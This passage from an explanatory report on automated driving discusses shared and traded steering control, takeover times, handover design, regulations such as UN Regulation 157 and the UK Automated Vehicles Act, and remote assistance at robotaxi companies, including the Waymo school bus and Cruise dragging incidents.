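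The paper's exploratory results, which it reports separately from these predictions, deserve much less confidence. Participants seemed to rate shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The two modes scored about the same for feeling understood and feeling responsible. Under shared control, more conflict on the wheel also went with feeling more in control, perhaps because these drivers usually won.

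The researchers looked for such links between seven ratings and nine measures of behaviour, first in all the data and then in each mode. Even if none were real, about nine would look significant by chance, and they report about a dozen in the text. One of these is unclear because they describe a positive link between time to collision and feeling understood under traded control but give a negative slope.

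Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. The researchers see this as a problem because it suggests that simply telling drivers they are responsible makes them feel responsible, even when the system may have limited their ability to fulfill that responsibility. The written comments varied more. One person felt less responsible when shared control forced them into certain moves, and another when traded control gave their hands nothing to do. Several felt less responsible on monotonous stretches or in light traffic and more responsible in dangerous moments, which fits the Tesla interviews.

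### Feeling understood by a car that can't adapt

The automation in this experiment followed the same recorded path whatever the driver did or wanted, so it couldn't have understood anybody. Drivers still felt more understood when it pushed against them less. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning may therefore be enough to create this feeling, without any intelligence or adaptation.

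Designers could easily misuse this finding by weakening the motor. Drivers would feel less resistance and might rate the car higher, but the software would still plan a path into the motorcyclist. A better test of tracking than driver ratings would be to give two drivers different goals, such as leaving a wide gap or returning to the lane early, and check whether the car's plans differ. In the Delft experiment, the car would have made the same plan for both drivers.

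However, tracking applies to the car and driver together. When a driver saw the motorcyclist and steered away, the car's path changed for a good reason, so shared control can support tracking through the driver's steering. The evidence for this would be the path the car took, and the ratings add little to that evidence.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from Delft's student and research community, and many had little experience with automated cars. They could not get hurt, so they may have taken more risks than they would on a real road. Someone in a real car would probably also brake for a motorcycle. Both controllers were deliberately simple, without warnings or paths that adapted to the driver, so the results may not apply to better versions of either. George and colleagues present their findings as preliminary evidence for a method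 of evaluation rather than general facts about drivers.

The failures also happened far more often than they would on a road, about once every 100 seconds of automated driving. Participants knew that failures were possible and soon had reason to expect them. The experiment therefore can't show which mode would work better after two uneventful hours, when a supervising driver's attention is most likely to have drifted.

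### Showing the car's plans and doubts

George and colleagues recommend that cars communicate their intentions through touch, sight and sound, but their experiment included no displays or sounds. Other researchers have tested many displays, and *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies.

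| What the display showed | Effect on the people using it |
|---|---|
| The car's own planned path | More trust |
| Predicted paths of other road users | Higher mental workload |
| Coloured shapes over the objects the car had detected | Better awareness of the situation, with no change in trust or workload |
| A simple human-like symbol for uncertainty | Better awareness and more trust |
| Abstract bars for uncertainty | Earlier takeovers and less trust |

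Showing uncertainty raised trust in one of the last two studies and lowered it in the other, but lower trust isn't necessarily worse. If a car can hardly detect the lane markings in heavy snow, a driver who trusts it less and takes over earlier is using the display well. Trust should rise and fall with the car's actual reliability, and an average trust rating doesn't measure whether it does.

Colley and colleagues' own experiment has the same difficulty. They asked 74 people to rate displays for a level 4 car online over three days. The display had 16 adjustable settings, such as whether to show the planned path and how transparent to make it. Some participants used designs by experts, some made their own, some left the design to an optimisation program, and one group saw no display. The program showed a design, collected the person's ratings, and used them to choose the next design, for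 up to 20 rounds on the first day.

Ratings were similar across all these groups on the first day. Over the next two days, the program kept adjusting the display for some people, while the others kept the display they had. Continued adjustment led to better ratings for workload, trust, predictability, perceived safety, appearance and acceptance. This suggests that a display can adapt to its user over several days without constantly asking for feedback.

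But the program's goals included increasing trust, not making it more accurate. A display that increases trust could make a poor car look as dependable as a good one. The participants also had no driving to supervise, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a level 2 driver with the same display would notice a motorcyclist the car had missed.

Displays can also face outwards. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared two ways of showing pedestrians how confident a car was about giving way at a crossing without traffic lights. Stating the confidence level on a display worked better than expressing it through the car's movement, and pedestrians preferred it. They also viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher. That is a reason for caution, because they might view an overconfident car just as positively. The result may not apply to drivers, who hold a steering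 wheel and can feel the car move.

### Speech and explanations

A display can show where the car is going, but explaining why usually requires words. Colley and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people had a better experience when the windscreen or a strip of lights showed the car's future path. Further explanations in a smartphone app did not improve it further.

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) analyzes existing research to examine cars that could hold a conversation with their drivers. Feng's main point is that a good conversation may not lead to good driving. In a 2026 test-track study by Lewis Cockram and colleagues, talking with a language model affected how sleepy people felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remains unclear whether they would have taken over the driving any better. Another study Feng cites found that drivers can rate the information in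 a takeover request more highly without becoming objectively more aware of the situation.

Wording matters too, because "I will yield" and "you can continue reading" commit the car to different actions and leave the driver with different duties. If software generates a new sentence each time, a small change in wording could overstate the system's certainty or seem to permit the driver to stop watching.

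Learned driving models add the risk that the car's path doesn't match the sentence describing it, as Yu and colleagues found. Drawing the path as a line on the windscreen avoids this mismatch, as long as the display takes the path directly from the planner. The display can't show what the car has failed to detect, but a driver might notice that the line runs through a motorcyclist.

### When more information makes things worse

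Every message takes some attention away from the road. Feng describes a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The car could check whether the driver has understood the scene by asking which lane is open, but at 100 km/h it would travel about 140 metres during a five-second exchange. Feng's rule is that a question is worth asking only if its contribution to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. The car would need a decent estimate of both, and it would have to keep driving safely while it waited, since the driver may not answer.

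Force on the steering wheel can overload people too. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) had 32 drivers in a simulator share control with the automation temporarily as they took over driving. This generally made takeovers safer. But drivers differed more when another vehicle had braked suddenly, mainly because some found sharing control mentally demanding. Gentle steering force that helps a driver resume control may therefore be too demanding when they are also trying to avoid a crash. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training could help.

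The display studies suggest the same. The car's own path is one line that the driver can compare with the road, but the predicted paths of everyone nearby may be a dozen lines, most of which require no action. A designer could hide these predicted paths until one crosses the car's path. The driver would then see less of what the software is doing but might be more likely to notice what matters.

### Stating a preference without taking over

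Drivers often disagree with how a car is driving but don't want to take over. They may want it to leave a larger gap or wait behind a cyclist. With traded control, drivers usually do this by changing a setting, such as the following distance in cruise control. Settings are clear and take little effort, but they cover only the preferences the designers thought of. A driver who can choose a longer gap to the car in front may have no way to ask for more room around bicycles.

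Shared control lets drivers resist the automation through the steering wheel. Petermeijer describes a test-track experiment in which the automation steered very close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which turned the automation off. They preferred shared control, which let them steer further from the car while the automation stayed on, although they felt the motor pushing back.

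The car can also learn from such corrections. Abbink mentions research in which the driver's corrections update the planned path, so the motor may stop pushing back in the same place next time. This would bring the controller itself closer to tracking, which the one in the Delft experiment couldn't do. However, a push on the wheel is ambiguous. If a driver steers left once to avoid a pothole, the software might wrongly conclude that they like to drive near the centre line. It could wait until the driver has made the same correction several times, or ask about it after the trip, when a question wouldn't distract the driver.

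Passengers can express almost any preference in speech, including ones the car should refuse. Feng cites a study in which passengers negotiated with an automated vehicle through a language model. They rated it favourably, but some tried to get around its refusal to speed. A wish to go faster is only a motivating reason in Veluwenkamp's sense, so the car shouldn't simply act on it.

Feng also separates a driver's preferences from agreement and readiness, which a car could wrongly treat as preferences. A driver who answers "yes" has agreed to one request, perhaps only to get back to the film. Readiness is the ability to drive at that moment, and neither a preference nor a "yes" proves it. The difference becomes more important if the car stores information about its driver between trips. Months of driving may show that someone likes brisk overtaking, but the car needs fresh evidence that they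 are awake and looking at the road before it gives them control.

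## Handing control between vehicle and driver

The earlier a car detects that it needs to hand over control, the more it can find out about its driver first. Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver watches a film. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers only part of the motorway, and the map shows that this part ends in two kilometres. The car will get there in 72 seconds, which is plenty of time for an orderly handover.

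### A planned handover, step by step

1. The car detects the limit. Here it only has to compare its position with the map, but heavy rain or faded lane markings are harder to predict.
2. It checks the driver. A camera can show whether the driver is in the seat and awake. If the driver is asleep, the car should start waking them now.
3. It issues a takeover request, a signal asking the human to resume driving, which regulations call a transition demand. With this much time, a mild signal can come first and an urgent one later.
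4. The driver works out what is happening on the road. They stop the film, look ahead, check the mirrors and perhaps notice a lorry alongside. The automation keeps driving in the meantime.
5. The car confirms the transfer. The automation should let go only when it has evidence that the driver has taken over. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, accepted hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button.
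6. If nobody responds, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. HAVEit's design kept the car stationary until the driver took over again.

The stop still carries some risk, particularly if the software cannot get the car to the hard shoulder and leaves it standing in a motorway lane at night.

### What disappears in an unplanned handover

Now suppose the car comes over a crest and its sensors detect a crashed vehicle 194 metres ahead, which is seven seconds away. The car has to go through the same steps in a rush. In a silent failure, such as the missed motorcyclist in the Delft simulator, most of those steps never happen.

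| Step | Planned limit | Sudden limit | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | A minute or more ahead | Seconds ahead | Missing |
| Check the driver | Time to wake them | Only the latest reading | No use, since the car sees no problem |
| Request a takeover | Mild, then urgent | Urgent at once | Missing |
| Rebuild awareness | Before steering | Partly while steering | Only if the driver happens to look |
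| Confirm the transfer | Full check | Brief check | Missing, unless the driver overrides |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Available | May have to start at once | Missing |

At level 2, the driver should at least be watching the road when the system fails without warning. A level 3 driver may be watching a film, so possibly nobody will see the danger.

Even when the car suddenly reaches a limit of its automation, it may not need its driver to prevent a crash. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs about 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h. It could therefore wait about 3.5 seconds for the driver and still stop before the wreck, as long as its brakes work and the road isn't slippery. Braking gently while it waits would give a slow driver more time, but the traffic behind would also have to react.

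### How long drivers take

The best evidence on whether 3.5 seconds is enough comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times for different groups and conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

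The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which makes causes easier to identify. The time budget in the first row is the time from the request until the car reaches its limit.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
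| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they are given more time, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where people had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position.

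The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would be a poor basis for a safety limit, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and some studies left out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants also often took over several times, and practice made them faster. The owner of a good level 3 car might be asked to take over once a month and respond more like a beginner each time.

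Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covers 51 studies, and its results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues on two points. It links urgent requests to longer takeover times and heavier traffic to shorter ones. On urgency, Zhang and colleagues are more convincing, because they had more studies and reached the same result with three methods. But the smaller analysis also links faster takeovers to harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Emergencies could explain this, since they make drivers respond both more quickly and more roughly. Whatever the reason, a car shouldn't treat a fast response as a sign that the driver has taken over well.

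### The time after the first response

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how well drivers took over control in a simulator at Delft. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, seven seconds before reaching a crash site. They had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return. There were 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre, and before each takeover request the drivers did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty.

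Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less satisfied and more at risk. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, although it didn't significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

The researchers divide the seven seconds into the takeover time, which ends with the driver's first conscious input, and the "takeover buffer", which is the time left. Drivers did best with a buffer of five to six seconds. However, the researchers never varied the seven-second budget, so a buffer of that length just means that the driver responded within one to two seconds. People may need five seconds to change lanes comfortably, or drivers who respond quickly may just do better.

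After each takeover, the participants also indicated how much time they would have liked. The medians roughly followed a line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

By this formula, people who take two seconds to respond want about 7.9 seconds in total, and people who take five want about 10.4. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Oddly, this gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds more time (9.35 seconds) than one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds (8.40 seconds).

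The proposed rule came closer to the time drivers wanted than a fixed budget of seven seconds did, reducing the average error by 13%. This is a weak test, because the rule's numbers came from the same drivers, who generally wanted more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have done as well. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a later review of 100 articles, found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. With these budgets, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average and had 6.0 seconds left, so most of the time was for what they do after their first response. A longer budget can be worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The right budget also depends on speed. One study in the review found seven seconds too long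 at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### What hands and eyes can show

Studies differ on when a takeover ends. Some treat it as over when the driver's hands return to the wheel. In their review, Liang and colleagues prefer to end it at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They note that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, possibly because it is mostly a reflex.

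A driver who puts their hands on the wheel has therefore responded to the alarm, but may not have understood what is happening on the road. The driver in the example could grab the wheel within a second while still looking at the film, and not notice the lorry alongside. The stricter definition doesn't test readiness either, because a panicked swerve towards the lorry would easily exceed two degrees.

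In a simulator study described in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers saw a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds and took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. Pressing a button is more deliberate than touching the wheel, but a driver can do either before looking up.

A camera facing the driver can follow the head and eyes, measure how often and for how long the eyes close, and in some designs recognise a phone in the driver's hand. These signals are useful because handheld devices and closed eyes each added more than a second to takeover time. In their review, Liang and colleagues consider visual attention and physical readiness well-tested predictors of takeover time and treat measures such as heart rate as optional.

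Cameras can't detect whether a driver has understood what they saw. In the Delft experiment's memory task, drivers watched a blue box and had to remember its earlier positions, so a camera would probably have recorded similar eye movements at every level of difficulty. Yet the harder versions left drivers closer to a collision. A car could check readiness better by testing whether the driver has looked at the particular hazard, such as the lorry, as well as at the road ahead, though a driver can look straight at a hazard and fail to notice it.

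### Returning control and losing track of the mode

To return control to the car, the driver requests automation. The car checks that its sensors work and that it is within its operational design domain, then accepts or refuses the request and displays the result. The driver should let go only after the car accepts. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, drivers returned control when they thought it was safe, but the measurements covered only the period up to the first lane change.

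A driver may press the button to hand over control and look away before noticing that the car has refused. A driver can also trigger an automatic return of control by accident, as with the traded control tested at Delft.

Mode confusion occurs when the driver is mistaken about what the automation is doing or who is in control. It can leave nobody driving, as in the example car that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe. If the driver and the software both steer, they work against each other. This is unpleasant but usually easier to fix than having nobody driving, because the driver can switch the automation off.

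BMW's 7 Series could combine two modes that were easy to confuse because the driver's hands were free in both. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, the level 2 motorway assistant let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they had to keep watching the road. The level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, let them look away, but only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. When a traffic jam cleared, a driver who switched from level 3 to level 2 had to remember that they could no longer read their messages.

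The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers may mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then trust it too much and pay less attention, while others distrust it and switch it off. It might help if cars displayed the driver's current duty, such as "watch the road", more prominently than the name of the mode.

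### Moving responsibility along with control

Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority, and authority shouldn't exceed ability, is particularly useful for handovers because all three can change within seconds. Control is a fourth element, since a person may have the ability and authority to steer without steering. The principle is that all four should change together. For the driver watching the film, that could work as follows.

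| Moment | Able to drive safely | Has authority to drive | In control | Responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film is playing | Car | Car; driver may take over | Car | Manufacturer |
| Request has just sounded | Car, for now | Car; driver may take over | Car | Manufacturer |
| Driver is ready and steering | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Nobody has responded | Car, but only to stop | Car | Car | Manufacturer, for the stop |

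The last row leaves open whether the driver is to blame for not responding, since the driver might have ignored the alarm or had a heart attack.

Flemisch and colleagues also separate authority to drive from authority to change who is driving. In HAVEit, the driver could choose the mode, while the car could usually only suggest one. The car could change the mode itself for emergency braking or if the driver ignored a takeover request. It could also start handing control back if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It did this because the driver was responsible, but it gives more of the driving to someone who has just become less able to do it. This is defensible only if the request makes the driver alert again and the car keeps control until then.

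The project knowingly made one exception to the principle by letting drivers override the car at any time, even in emergencies where they would react too late. The law at the time required this. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later connected these ideas to meaningful human control and accountability in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

### Handing over a moral conflict

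Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h when it detects a fallen motorcyclist 40 metres ahead. It can't stop in time, and swerving would take it towards a mechanic on the hard shoulder. It will reach the motorcyclist in about a second and a half.

Serious arguments favor letting the driver decide who is put at risk. Unlike software, a person can be held accountable for that decision. The driver may also be willing to accept a danger that no manufacturer has the right to impose on them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want humans to decide when a system should depart from its moral operational design domain (ODD), and this choice seems serious enough to leave to a human as well.

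The main argument against handing over control here is that the driver wouldn't really be deciding. People in the studies took an average of 2.72 seconds to begin responding, and by then this car would have hit the motorcyclist. A faster driver might react by reflex but could not make a moral judgement. The handover would still make the driver look responsible, much as in the failure of tracing that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe, where the maker shifts responsibility to the buyer. A rule that designers chose in advance is also a human decision, and other people can examine it before anyone gets hurt.

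When a crash is imminent, the car should brake as hard as it can and follow the rules its designers set, while leaving an attentive driver free to intervene. Supporters of handover could fairly object that designers can't foresee every case and that the public never agreed to their rules, but an alarm a second before impact doesn't solve either problem.

In slower conflicts, the driver has the time and information to make a real decision. For example, a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double line can safely stay there for a minute while its driver considers whether to take over.

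### How the rules divide the work

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorway-type roads. It originally allowed up to 60 km/h, and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 driver assistance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that the authorities have approved as self-driving, including ones that sometimes need a person to take over.

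| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 | UK Act, with a person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Stay available and respond to requests | Watch the road constantly | Stay fit to drive and respond to requests |
| What the car must check | That the driver is available | That the driver is engaged | Depends on the approval requirements |
| If the person doesn't respond | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Stronger warnings, then a stop | The car must deal with it safely |

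Regulation 157 follows Flemisch's principle quite closely. The system must keep checking for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. After a transition demand, it keeps driving and normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it can start sooner after a severe failure. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the system switches off only once it has also confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road.

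Ten seconds would be enough for drivers who take up to about 4.5 seconds to respond, according to Liang and colleagues' formula. That comfortably includes the average driver, but probably not one who has dozed off. However, a driver who misses the ten seconds can still take over during the minimal risk manoeuvre.

Regulation 171 fits the principle less well. The driver has authority and responsibility throughout, but their ability depends on constant attention, which tends to fade during long periods of supervision. Monitoring the driver can reduce this mismatch but not remove it.

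Amendments to both regulations were on the agenda for a UN meeting in June 2026, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The requirements described here come from the earlier texts, so some details may have changed.

The UK Act calls a person a "user-in-charge" if they are in a position to control the vehicle while the automation is driving. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company behind the system, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the driving.

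The immunity continues during the transition period after a request and ends when the user takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. This makes sense for someone who ignores the alarm to finish a film. But someone who has fallen ill can become legally responsible again while still unable to drive, which Flemisch's principle is supposed to prevent. A court could presumably take the illness into account, but the person would first have to defend themselves.

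In June 2025, the British government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers in Britain can't yet rely on the protection.

### The new UN regulation and the cars on sale

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems is close to adoption. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations voted for it on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system is safe enough.

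The regulation isn't yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months. If they don't, it will take effect around the end of January 2027, with the provisional title Regulation 185.

The best-known level 3 cars are no longer sold. BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 until mid-2026. Auto.cz reports that it cost roughly €6,000 and worked only on approved German motorways. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said too few customers wanted it.

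Mercedes-Benz left its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class and EQS. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, has admitted the system came too early. In Germany it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, describes it as the only certified level 3 product available to US drivers. There it cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at no more than 40 mph.

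Neither company has given up on level 3. Mercedes-Benz is working on a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h but hasn't announced a date, and Post pointed to rapid progress in China. For now, both companies are concentrating on level 2 systems that work on more roads and at higher speeds. Buyers get more automation but have to supervise all of it. Under Flemisch's principle, this is worse than level 3, because the car does more of the driving while the driver remains responsible for the whole trip.

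## Human control over vehicles without a driver

A level 4 robotaxi has nobody to hand control to, because its passengers aren't expected to drive and may not have a driving licence. People still determine what the car does, but most of them do so before the trip begins.

| Who | What they control | When |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | How the car reacts to a pedestrian or a collision | Months or years ahead |
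| Fleet operators | Where the cars run and how many people support them | Days or weeks ahead |
| Remote staff | Answers to questions the car can't settle | Within seconds |
| Road authorities | Crossings, lanes, signals and speed limits | Mostly years ahead |
| Lawmakers and regulators | Traffic law and permits | Years ahead, though a regulator can suspend a permit at once |

Of these people, usually only the remote staff can respond to a particular situation while it is happening.

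### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a radio link. A remote assistant only gives the car information or advice, and the car's software decides whether and how to act on it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

Seven companies, including Aurora and Tesla, answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Six said their staff don't drive vehicles remotely. Tesla said its staff can do so as a last resort, taking over only at 2 mph or less and then driving at up to 10 mph. This allows Tesla to move a stranded car without sending somebody to it.

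Waymo, which runs the largest of the robotaxi fleets described in the letters, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training. It also said the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it met the industry's definition of assistance.

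### One question about a school bus

The software in Waymo's cars normally sends a request for help without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification. The software stays in control of the car in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If the agent does answer, the software can accept or reject the advice, and the agent moves on to the next request.

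The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a request that went wrong, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction.

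1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. A month earlier, after a regulator had begun looking into similar incidents, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

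All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The assurance may be true of only some advice. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect. In Austin, the agent wrongly told the car that there was no active school bus, and the car stopped waiting because it relied on that answer.

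The Senate report also raises two other possible explanations, that the agent had no US driving licence and that the connection was slow. Neither seems likely. The Waymo staff who lack US licences work in the Philippines, while this agent was in Michigan. A slow connection would probably have mattered little because the bus was standing still with its signals on. The investigators haven't yet determined the cause.

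Before the agent answered, the car was tracking the lawmakers' reason for requiring traffic to stop, which is to protect children. The answer from the human in the loop ended that tracking. It would be unfair to blame only the agent, because somebody at Waymo had also decided that one person's one-word answer was enough to send the car past a possible school bus. A safer design could require a second person to agree before the car moves.

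### Staffing and delay

Waymo (2026) reports having about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously, so whether this is enough depends on how often the cars need an answer from them. None of the seven companies would disclose that.

According to public figures, Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride produced one request that needed a human answer, an agent would have less than two minutes for each, and even less at busy times, which would encourage hasty answers. If only one ride in 50 did, the agent would spend most of the shift waiting for rare events, which people are bad at.

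The companies did disclose some working conditions. The delays below are for sending information one way between car and agent, and come from the letters and the Senate report.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | About 9 hours |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
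| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | Not given |

A car travelling at 35 mph covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds. A delay that long would be a serious problem for a remote driver, and the Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters much less when an assistant is advising a stationary car, and the companies say that their vehicles can stop safely without a connection. An assistant's time to look and think adds more delay than the network does. Waymo gives the total only as "a matter of seconds", so its agents can't be expected to prevent a collision.

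### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with the authorities.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. The robotaxi then hit her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, this happened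 because the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

Pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre, and people have a good reason for it, since a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. But they have a much stronger reason not to move a car when somebody may be underneath it. The robotaxi failed to track that reason, because once it had classified the crash as a side impact, it would have pulled over whether or not a woman was under it.

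A driver would probably have known that they had hit a person and might have got out to look. Calvert and colleagues describe a similar problem at sea. A review of 100 shipping accidents concluded that crewless ships would run aground less often, but that the consequences would probably be worse because nobody would be on board to deal with them.

Remote staff had little chance to help, because even at walking pace a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds, and an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer. They could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for them. The designers therefore had the best opportunity to intervene, long before the crash. They could have made the car stay where it was after any collision that might involve a person, until a human had checked. This would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic unnecessarily, but that seems a reasonable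 tradeoff.

The NTSB reports that a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, after braking from 17 mph, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. Yet Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from an agent. Waymo didn't explain in the letter what a car does if it can't determine whether somebody is underneath.

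### Who answered for it

Most of the known consequences for Cruise concerned what it said after the crash. Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it had dragged her. In meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but connection problems interfered and they didn't mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

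On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that the missing information was part of the reason. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Many of those who lost their jobs presumably had nothing to do with the crash or the meetings.

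These measures mostly address public accountability and do less to establish who chose the pullover response and what that person knew. Koopman (2024), who analysed the two commissioned reports, similarly describes the main one as largely about who knew what and who told whom, while the technical one is partly redacted. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. The report would therefore be little help to an investigator tracing the decision beyond Cruise to its owner, GM.

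### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, as long as each has a "technical supervisor". This must be an identifiable human being, not a company, who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance.

If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a lorry is blocking its lane, the process works roughly like this:

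1. The vehicle stops safely, proposes a way to continue, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
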